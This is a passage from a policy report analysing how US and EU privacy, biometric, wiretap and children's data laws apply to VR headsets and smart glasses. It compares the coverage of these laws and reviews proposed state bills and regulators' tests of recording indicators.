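The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The country's strongest biometric statute, a 2008 Illinois law, reflects worries about fingerprint payments. The Illinois General Assembly found that many people were wary of biometrics tied to their finances and that the technology's full consequences were not yet known.

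The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier by a fixed list: a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting one. The law also covers "biometric information", which is information based on an identifier and used to identify someone.

The list of identifiers in Illinois's biometric privacy statute does not include movement, and the statute expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height. A game company could therefore repeat the *Beat Saber* study on its own players without collecting any identifier the statute covers.

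Eye data is harder to classify because one camera can serve several purposes. Unlocking a headset by recognising the wearer's iris almost certainly requires an iris scan. Gaze direction only shows where the eye points, so the shopping app's record would probably fall outside the law, even though it might reveal more about the customer than the iris pattern. A plaintiff could argue that the headset had to scan the eye to calculate gaze, and the outcome might depend on whether its images captured the iris in enough detail.

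Hand and face tracking are also arguable cases. A skeleton of finger joints includes the length of each finger, which resembles "hand geometry", and an avatar system measures how parts of the face move. The company would reply that it did not use either kind of data to identify anyone.

Even a faceprint, which looks like the easiest case, may fall outside the Illinois law. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had processed his face in friends' photographs. Facebook had computed a string of numbers for each face and compared it with users' stored templates. A federal appeals court agreed that the law can protect non-users, but ruled for Meta because these numbers could not identify him. A glasses maker could use the same reasoning to argue that an unmatched and immediately deleted faceprint is not an identifier. The argument would be weaker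 for software that keeps unknown faces for later matching, as the NameTag code would have done.

Illinois law is stricter than EU law in that it has no household exemption. Its definition of a "private entity" includes "any individual", so a wearer who collects strangers' faceprints could be liable as well as the manufacturer. The definition excludes state and local government agencies.

### Texas, Washington and California

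Texas protects nearly the same identifiers as Illinois. A business must inform people and get their consent before capturing one for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. An amendment in force since January 2026 clarifies that a picture of someone online does not by itself count as consent, unless that person made it public. It also exempts much AI training, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

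Washington's 2017 biometric law covers unique biological patterns used to identify a person, but excludes data generated from photographs and video. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is much broader. It covers gait patterns that contain identifying information, and health information that a company infers from data unrelated to health, including by machine learning. A company that inferred a Washington player's mental health from game movements would generally need consent, and the player could sue over a violation. The Act does not protect people in their role as employees.

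California also protects some behavioural data. JD Supra's *Is the CCPA's definition of "biometric information" broader* contrasts Illinois's list with that of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which includes gait patterns and exercise data that contain identifying information. More importantly for a logged-in user, the Act's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to profile a consumer's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. This covers the shopping app's guesses if the business is large enough for the Act to apply. Customers could ask to see or delete these guesses, but the Act usually lets a business make them without asking first.

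### Neural data

Several states have passed laws on data from the nervous system. Their definitions exclude much of what headsets collect, so the laws suit eye tracking and muscle sensors less well than they might appear to.

California's definition of neural data covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. It therefore excludes a guess about someone's thoughts based on their gaze. Montana's law explicitly excludes downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and movement. Colorado's law covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems, but protects the data only if a company uses or intends to use it for identification. Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord).

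The wristband of the Meta Ray-Ban Display records muscle activity triggered by peripheral nerves. California might treat the raw signal as neural data, since the nerves drive the muscles, but a company could argue that the band measures only the muscles. Connecticut's definition of neural data appears to exclude the signal. Pupil size falls outside most of these laws, although it may reveal more about a person's emotions than the muscle signal for a pinch gesture.

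### Wiretap claims

Wiretap laws protect communications, so their coverage does not depend on a list of body parts. Federal law generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one party consents, while California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential.

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses in a San Francisco flat records a private conversation with a friend. The wearer's consent would normally satisfy federal law, but California law would also require the friend's. If the glasses also pick up two neighbours talking quietly next door, neither party to that conversation has consented. A conversation shouted in the street would be unlikely to count as confidential.

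If the sound is sent to a cloud assistant, a court may also have to decide whether the AI company is a third party listening in or merely a tool of the wearer. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned AI that assisted call centres, a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A similar argument could help plaintiffs who have brought wiretap claims over Meta's glasses.

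Wiretap law is poorly suited to data without words. Silent video contains no conversation, and a record of head positions is not obviously a message to anyone. A nod to a friend in social VR might count as communication, but most motion data would not.

### Children

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to others that know a user is a child. The Federal Trade Commission revised the rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026.

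The revised rule adds biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise a person, and gives gait patterns and faceprints as examples. The Commission had proposed including all data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, but dropped that wording. Motion telemetry that could identify a child therefore probably qualifies for protection, while the same data used only to guess the child's mood fits the biometric definition less well.

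The rule closes much of this gap for children who have accounts. It also covers information about a child that a service collects from them and combines with an identifier, such as a username that works as contact details or a number used to track the device over time. If a game logs an eleven-year-old's movements under such an identifier, its operator needs parental consent whether or not the movements could identify anyone. The rule therefore protects logged-in children better than Illinois law protects logged-in adults, but it gives less protection to a child who walks past someone else's smart glasses, because the company has arguably not collected anything online from that child.

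### Government access

Once a platform stores a recording, the authorities can demand it. In the United States, police generally need a warrant for the stored contents of communications, which would probably include video a wearer sent to an assistant. They can get many other account records with a court order that requires less evidence. Motion telemetry might fall into this second group, or outside the Stored Communications Act if the company was not providing a communication or storage service that the Act covers.

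The Constitution may give headset data more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, even though the phone company already had it. Months of gaze data or a headset's map of a bedroom could be at least as revealing, so a defendant could reasonably argue for extending the ruling to them. But government agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and they could try to do the same with headset data if anyone sold it.

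When police process data to investigate crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. It allows them to use biometric data for identification only when strictly necessary. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order many online service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence directly, normally within ten days.

In both the United States and Europe, the most reliable protection is for the company not to hold the data at all. If eye images stay on the headset, police could still seize the device, but they could not get the images from the manufacturer.

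### Identifiers and inferences

Brittan Heller, a human rights lawyer, set out the main criticism of biometric law in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2020). Heller argued that such laws focus on identifying people, while immersive devices can also reveal what people like and how they react. Heller called the use of bodily data to learn these things "biometric psychography". A law limited to identifiers may not cover a platform that already knows who a customer is and uses their gaze to learn what attracts or frightens them.

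The Illinois statute supports this criticism, because it would require a written release for an iris scan that unlocks a headset but probably not for a year of gaze data collected after the headset is unlocked. *Unpacking the Privacy Implications of Extended Reality* (Berrick and Spivack, 2023) also finds it unclear how privacy laws apply to some XR data, and notes that US rules on biometrics differ between states. *From the Physical World to a Mediated Reality* (Hine, 2026) examines the GDPR, the AI Act and EU rules on platforms and product safety, and finds gaps there too.

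The contrary view is that general law already covers inferences, so people should not look to biometric law for protection. Four Australian regulators take roughly this position in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum's *Examination of technology* (2025). They conclude that existing privacy, consumer, competition and online safety laws can address potential harms from immersive devices, "where those frameworks apply", but that reforms under consideration could strengthen the response. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever kind of data is involved. A company that promised to use gaze data only for rendering and then sold inferences about customers' interests to advertisers would be an obvious target.

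EU law largely covers these inferences. Under the GDPR, a guess about a logged-in player is personal data, and stricter rules apply if it concerns health. The law is weaker in practice, because regulators cannot see inferences inside a company's servers, players are unlikely to ask for a copy of a score they have never heard of, and many people will press "accept" to start a game. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law also gives people too little power to challenge how companies evaluate them.

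In the United States, Heller's criticism remains strong. Laws in California and Washington expressly cover some inferences, but a person in a state without a general privacy law may have to rely on rules that apply only when a company breaks a promise, the user is a child or a conversation is recorded. The table applies these rules to the four cases, with separate rows where a different user or purpose changes the result.

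| Practice | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| A game company identifies an anonymous player by movement | Covered, with special protection | Arguable in California and Washington, which name gait; uncovered by the Illinois and Texas biometric laws |
| A game company guesses a logged-in player's mental health from movement | Covered, with special protection | Covered in Washington; covered in California as an inference; uncovered by the Illinois and Texas biometric laws |
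| A shopping app guesses interest from gaze | Covered as profiling; AI Act duties arguable | Covered in California if the business is large enough; probably uncovered in Illinois |
| An employer infers workers' emotions from gaze or facial movement | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Mostly uncovered by biometric laws; face tracking arguable in Illinois |
| A company computes a stranger's faceprint to name them | Covered, normally requiring explicit consent | Covered in Illinois and Texas; arguable if the faceprint cannot identify anyone |
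| A private wearer computes a stranger's faceprint | Arguable, because of the household exemption | Covered in Illinois; uncovered in Texas without a commercial purpose |
| A wearer sends first-person video to a cloud model | Covered for the company; arguable for the wearer | Arguable for recorded speech; silent video mostly uncovered by biometric and wiretap laws |

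## New rules proposed for immersive devices

Most bills on immersive devices are about smart glasses that film strangers. Proposals to limit what companies keep or infer about wearers come mostly from scholars, campaigners and regulators, and few have become bills.

### Limits on what companies keep

The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), a compilation of regulators' positions going back to 2014, advises companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and to delete raw sensor readings once software has extracted the necessary information. It also advises against storing data "just in case" it becomes useful.

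A headset can follow this advice and still leave revealing data available. Meta says the Quest Pro deletes its eye images, but approved apps still receive gaze directions. A stronger rule would cover gaze directions too. Louis Rosenberg, who imagined the virtual couple advertising a car, has proposed that platforms track movement and gaze only to run the experience and keep no records afterwards.

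Other proposals restrict secondary use of data. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities note that people do not record a scene to improve a company's AI, so the company needs a separate legal ground to use the recording for that purpose. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, adds that the company must tell users about this use.

Law professor Ana Beduschi proposes combining these principles with technical standards and with privacy-protecting technology that is on by default, according to the University of Exeter's *Growth of extended reality tech means new “enhanced” regulation needed*. Users could also turn off intrusive features such as location tracking. Daniel Berrick and Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, also favour processing data on the device where possible.

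These limits have drawbacks. A strict deletion rule would stop the *Beat Saber* leaderboard from keeping the recordings that players use to check one another's scores, unless players could opt out of the rule. On-device processing is still slow for AI assistants, as the tests of SAGE showed. A developer could also get round a ban on secondary use by declaring at the outset that a game analyses movement "to personalise play", which could cover a great deal of profiling.

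EFF also argues that the government should need a warrant to get the accurate models that headsets can build of the inside of a home, even when a company holds the data.

### Limits on what companies infer

Brittan Heller proposes a new legal category of data called "biometric psychography". It covers information about a person's body or behaviour used to measure their reactions over time, and so to learn about their feelings and interests. If a shopping app showed a customer 50 sofas and recorded how long they looked at each one and how much their pupils widened, Illinois's biometric law probably would not cover the record. Heller's category would, because the record pairs each reaction with the sofa that caused it.

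A legislature could then require consent before a company used such records, or forbid some uses. The definition would be difficult to draft. A broad one would cover most interactive software, since even a rhythm game that counts missed blocks measures reactions. A narrower one could apply only when a company uses the reactions to infer preferences or states of mind, but regulators would find that harder to check.

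A ban on certain uses would apply whether or not users consent. Rosenberg has argued for banning the use of facial expressions, pupil size and vital signs in promotion. Beduschi says companies should avoid emotional profiling generally, partly because wrong assumptions about people can harm them. A ban limited to advertising would allow helpful uses such as tutoring.

The main objection to an advertising ban is that it addresses a practice nobody has documented. But a ban would cost companies little if none of them does this, and it would be easier to pass before anyone's income depended on the practice. It would still allow a free game to use players' reactions to keep them playing for longer and then show them ordinary adverts.

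### Three state bills

By April 2026, at least ten US states had considered bills that mentioned smart glasses or AI glasses, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators’ eyes*. Most, including one that Utah enacted, concerned schools. Three broader measures take different approaches:

| | California SB 1130 | Louisiana Act 965 | Pennsylvania HB 2603 |
|---|---|---|---|
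| Status | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 | In force since 1 August 2026 | Approved by a House committee in October 2026 |
| Devices | Most wearables that can record or transmit sound or video | Glasses that record | Smart glasses |
| What wearers must do | Get explicit consent in private areas of shops and offices; leave the recording indicator working | Notify everyone in a conversation before recording or transcribing it | Leave the recording indicator working and unobstructed |
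| What makers must do | Fit a prominent light, sound or other indicator from 2028 | Nothing | Fit a visible indicator; not identify non-users from biometric data |

Supporters of the California bill wanted to protect people in places such as changing rooms and medical examination rooms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026) quotes Consumer Reports, a consumer group, on a woman who noticed during a bikini wax that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they were not recording, but the woman could not check. Consumer Reports also said some people were willing to disable the recording light for as little as $60. Unions supported the bill because influencers had secretly filmed restaurant staff.

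A business coalition led by TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, objected to the bill's wording. It argued that restaurants could be liable for staff headsets, and that manufacturers could be liable for what their customers filmed. It also said the phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" was too vague for a criminal law. For example, someone filming a relative in a doctor's waiting room might catch another patient in the background.

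Legislators met several of these objections but did not fix the waiting-room problem. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), excluded staff headsets and ordinary wireless earphones. It also protected manufacturers from liability under the recording offence merely for making a device, and removed individuals' right to sue over that offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, reports that Newsom agreed legislation was needed but thought this bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices, and that it duplicated existing law. His point about smartwatches is fair, since the bill's definition included any worn device that could record sound. His duplication claim is weaker, because existing recording offences do not require manufacturers to fit an indicator. Both houses had passed the bill with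 more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

The bill also left a gap in its coverage of face recognition. It defined "capture" as storing sound or video, or sending it to someone else, and excluded temporary processing. Glasses could therefore have scanned a stranger's face and shown the wearer a name without a light, provided they deleted the picture immediately and it never left the wearer's own devices.

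The bill that became Louisiana's law originally required consent, but legislators reduced this to notice, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026). A wearer can therefore comply by announcing the recording and continuing even if the other person objects. The law also covers transcription, so it applies to an assistant that saves a written record of a conversation but no audio.

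The enacted text, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026), has wide exceptions. It does not apply to someone who records a conversation between other people, and it exempts recordings that participants make in their own workplaces, so it might not help the woman at the waxing salon. Victims must also sue and prove actual damages from unlawful recording "and dissemination". The official summary, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 965 (HB 410)* (2026), has "or" instead of "and". If courts follow the statute, someone secretly recorded may have no claim when the recording never leaves the wearer's phone. The state's press association opposed the bill, warning that it could hinder journalism.

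Pennsylvania's bill is the only one of the three that deals directly with face recognition. State representative Joe Ciresi introduced it in June to require a visible recording indicator, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. Moneywise quotes provisions that would also require retailers to give buyers a separate written notice of the rules. Sataua reports that by October the legislation included a ban on devices identifying non-users from their biometric data. If the ban has no exception for consent, it would stop a blind person's glasses from recognising a friend who had agreed to be identified.

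### Regulators and the recording light

All these indicator rules depend on people noticing the indicator. As soon as the first Ray-Ban model appeared, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company (then called Facebook) to demonstrate that the light was "an effective means" of telling people that someone was filming them (Reuters' *Ireland raises privacy question over Facebook smart glasses* (2021)). Italy's regulator shared the concern.

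Hamburg's regulator has since tested the light. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes a 53-page report for which investigators took a pair apart and examined the app. They found the light practically invisible outdoors and useful only to someone standing close and looking straight at the frame. On second-generation glasses, it did not come on when the wearer asked the assistant about their surroundings.

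Some stickers and paints blocked the light without triggering the safeguard that disables the camera. The glasses also checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover it a second later and keep filming. Sataua reports that Meta announced further measures against tampering in July 2026 and says it removes adverts for services that disable the light. Neither step would make an uncovered light easier to see in sunlight.

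The Hamburg regulator's legal conclusions are stricter than any of the state bills. In its view, EU law can make wearers, as well as Meta, responsible for the data of people they record, and bystanders do not learn enough from the dim light to give valid consent. A wearer relying on consent would have to announce the recording or wear a sign. If the wearer's settings allow Meta to train AI on the data, the exemption for household activities no longer applies, and the regulator found no realistic legal basis for using bystanders' data in this way. It accepted that a blind user's need for help might outweigh a bystander's objection in particular cases. A court could reject this reading of the law, but if the regulator is right, many ordinary uses of the glasses are already unlawful in the EU.

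Germany could also ban Meta's glasses. Thomas Fuchs, head of the Hamburg authority, bases the argument for a ban on a law against recording devices disguised as everyday objects, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. German authorities took a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, off the market under the same law in 2017. Meta could reply that a camera with a warning light is not disguised, so the light's visibility is legally important. Carey (2026) reports in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* that Fuchs has also discussed possible policies with Irish officials.

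Other authorities have mostly issued advice. *Smart glasses* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, advises wearers to inform people nearby, get consent before posting pictures of them, and turn the glasses off wherever they would have to turn off a phone. CNIL also surveyed 2,128 adults in January, and 67% considered the glasses a privacy risk. It wants to develop a common approach with other European regulators. Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether its proposed changes to data law would weaken protection, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*.

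The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' collection includes a 2015 proposal from an international group of regulators that very small devices could broadcast a signal when recording. A bystander's phone could pick up the signal and show an alert. Unlike a recording light, this would work in sunlight and for blind bystanders, but only for people carrying a suitable phone, and it would not show which person in a crowd was recording. The signal would also have to omit any fixed identifier, or shops could use it to track the wearer.

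### Bans by courts, schools and venues

Institutions can ban smart glasses without new legislation. Courts in New York State and Philadelphia have done so, and the glasses are restricted in some examination rooms. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) also mentions bans at British restaurants and other venues, and a UK petition to prohibit their sale.

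These bans suit places where the harm is obvious, such as a courtroom with a frightened witness. They also protect bystanders without requiring them to notice a light or sue. But manufacturers design the glasses to look ordinary, so a waiter may not be able to tell which customers are wearing them. A court that already searches visitors can enforce a ban much more reliably than a restaurant can. Many people also have prescription lenses in their smart glasses and cannot simply take them off. Blind customers may need an exception like the one California's bill would have given people using assistive technology.

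### The case against special rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has argued since 2021 that legislators should not write privacy laws for one technology. ITIF's *Balancing User Privacy and Innovation in Augmented and Virtual Reality* points out that a headset combines many sensors with different risks. A single rule for all of them would restrict harmless uses and leave gaps elsewhere, while rules for particular sensors would soon be out of date. ITIF prefers a federal privacy law covering all technologies.

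ITIF divides data into four types: what others can observe and copy, what a user provides or generates, what software computes from this, and labels such as usernames. Heart rate, for example, is the second type, and an estimate of calories burned is the third. ITIF supported some new rules, recommending transparency and choice requirements for personal information inferred from biometric data, which is close to the gap Heller identified. The disagreement is mainly over whether informing users and giving them a choice is enough.

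It took a similar position on smart glasses in 2026. Ambrose calls rules aimed at immersive technology premature, noting that every US state already has laws on recording conversations and that anyone can livestream from a phone without a warning light. This argument is persuasive for secretly recorded conversations but less so for silent video, which those laws mostly do not cover. A raised phone is also easier to notice than glasses.

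Ambrose suggests that legislators could target accessories that block the recording light, as they already do with radar jammers and with covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. Industry might accept this, since TechNet's coalition told California legislators that it did not object to liability for people who make, sell or use such products, but wanted it limited to those who knowingly sold them for that purpose. A narrow law on these accessories therefore seems the easiest to pass, though it would not address lights that are too dim to see.

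The four Australian regulators in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum also rely mainly on general law. Their concerns extend beyond privacy to scams, gambling, disinformation and abuse in lifelike virtual spaces, a range that would be hard to cover in one statute about headsets. They also point to economy-wide changes, including privacy legislation passed in 2024 and anti-scam legislation in 2025.

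Hine proposes that the more fully a platform represents and controls a user's body and surroundings, the greater its duty should be to treat that user fairly, much as public authorities must follow fair procedures. A company that removes someone from a virtual world where they work and meet friends might, for example, have to give reasons and allow an appeal. Such a law would not be tied to one product, but legislators would need a way to measure how immersive a service is. It would also do little about glasses without displays, which hardly change what the wearer experiences but can record everyone else.

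### Two test cases

The table shows how three of the proposed rules, if adopted, would apply to the NameTag code, which reached millions of phones without being switched on, and to the escape-room game that secretly tested its players.

| Proposal | Dormant face recognition | Game that profiles players | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid deletion and no secondary use of sensor data | No effect while switched off; once on, could stop the app from keeping unknown faces | Would forbid inferring fitness from movement or languages from gaze | Privacy regulators; platforms, through app-store rules |
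| Biometric psychography as a legal category | No effect, because recognising a face does not measure a reaction | Would require consent for inferences from gaze | State attorneys general, or players if the law let them sue |
| Pennsylvania's ban on identifying non-users | Would forbid switching it on, but probably not distributing the code | No effect | Probably state officials |

None of the three would clearly have kept the dormant code off people's phones, because it had not yet collected anything or identified anyone. Pennsylvania's ban might still have discouraged Meta from building it, since the company could not have used it there. To prevent distribution, a law would have to require companies to disclose face-recognition software or get approval for it before release.

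Rules requiring on-device processing would also have done little to protect strangers from NameTag, which was designed to compare faces on the phone. Such rules keep data off the company's servers, but the wearer would still have learned the stranger's name.

A rule limited to movement and gaze data would miss the game's hidden cognitive test, which used players' answers to puzzles and was one of the most sensitive things the game measured. A rule on health inferences from any source would cover the test, and Washington's health data law and the GDPR already cover such inferences in many cases. A ban on secondary use would also need to stop the developer from getting around it by listing "cognitive assessment" among the game's purposes.

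Both cases would be hard to detect. When Hamburg's investigators examined Meta's app, they found empty database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group", but could not confirm that recognition was active. They also could not read most of the app's encrypted traffic. The game would be even harder to detect, because its developer could receive ordinary-looking movement data and calculate the scores on a private server. A regulator would need the power to inspect that server, and probably a tip from someone who worked for the developer.
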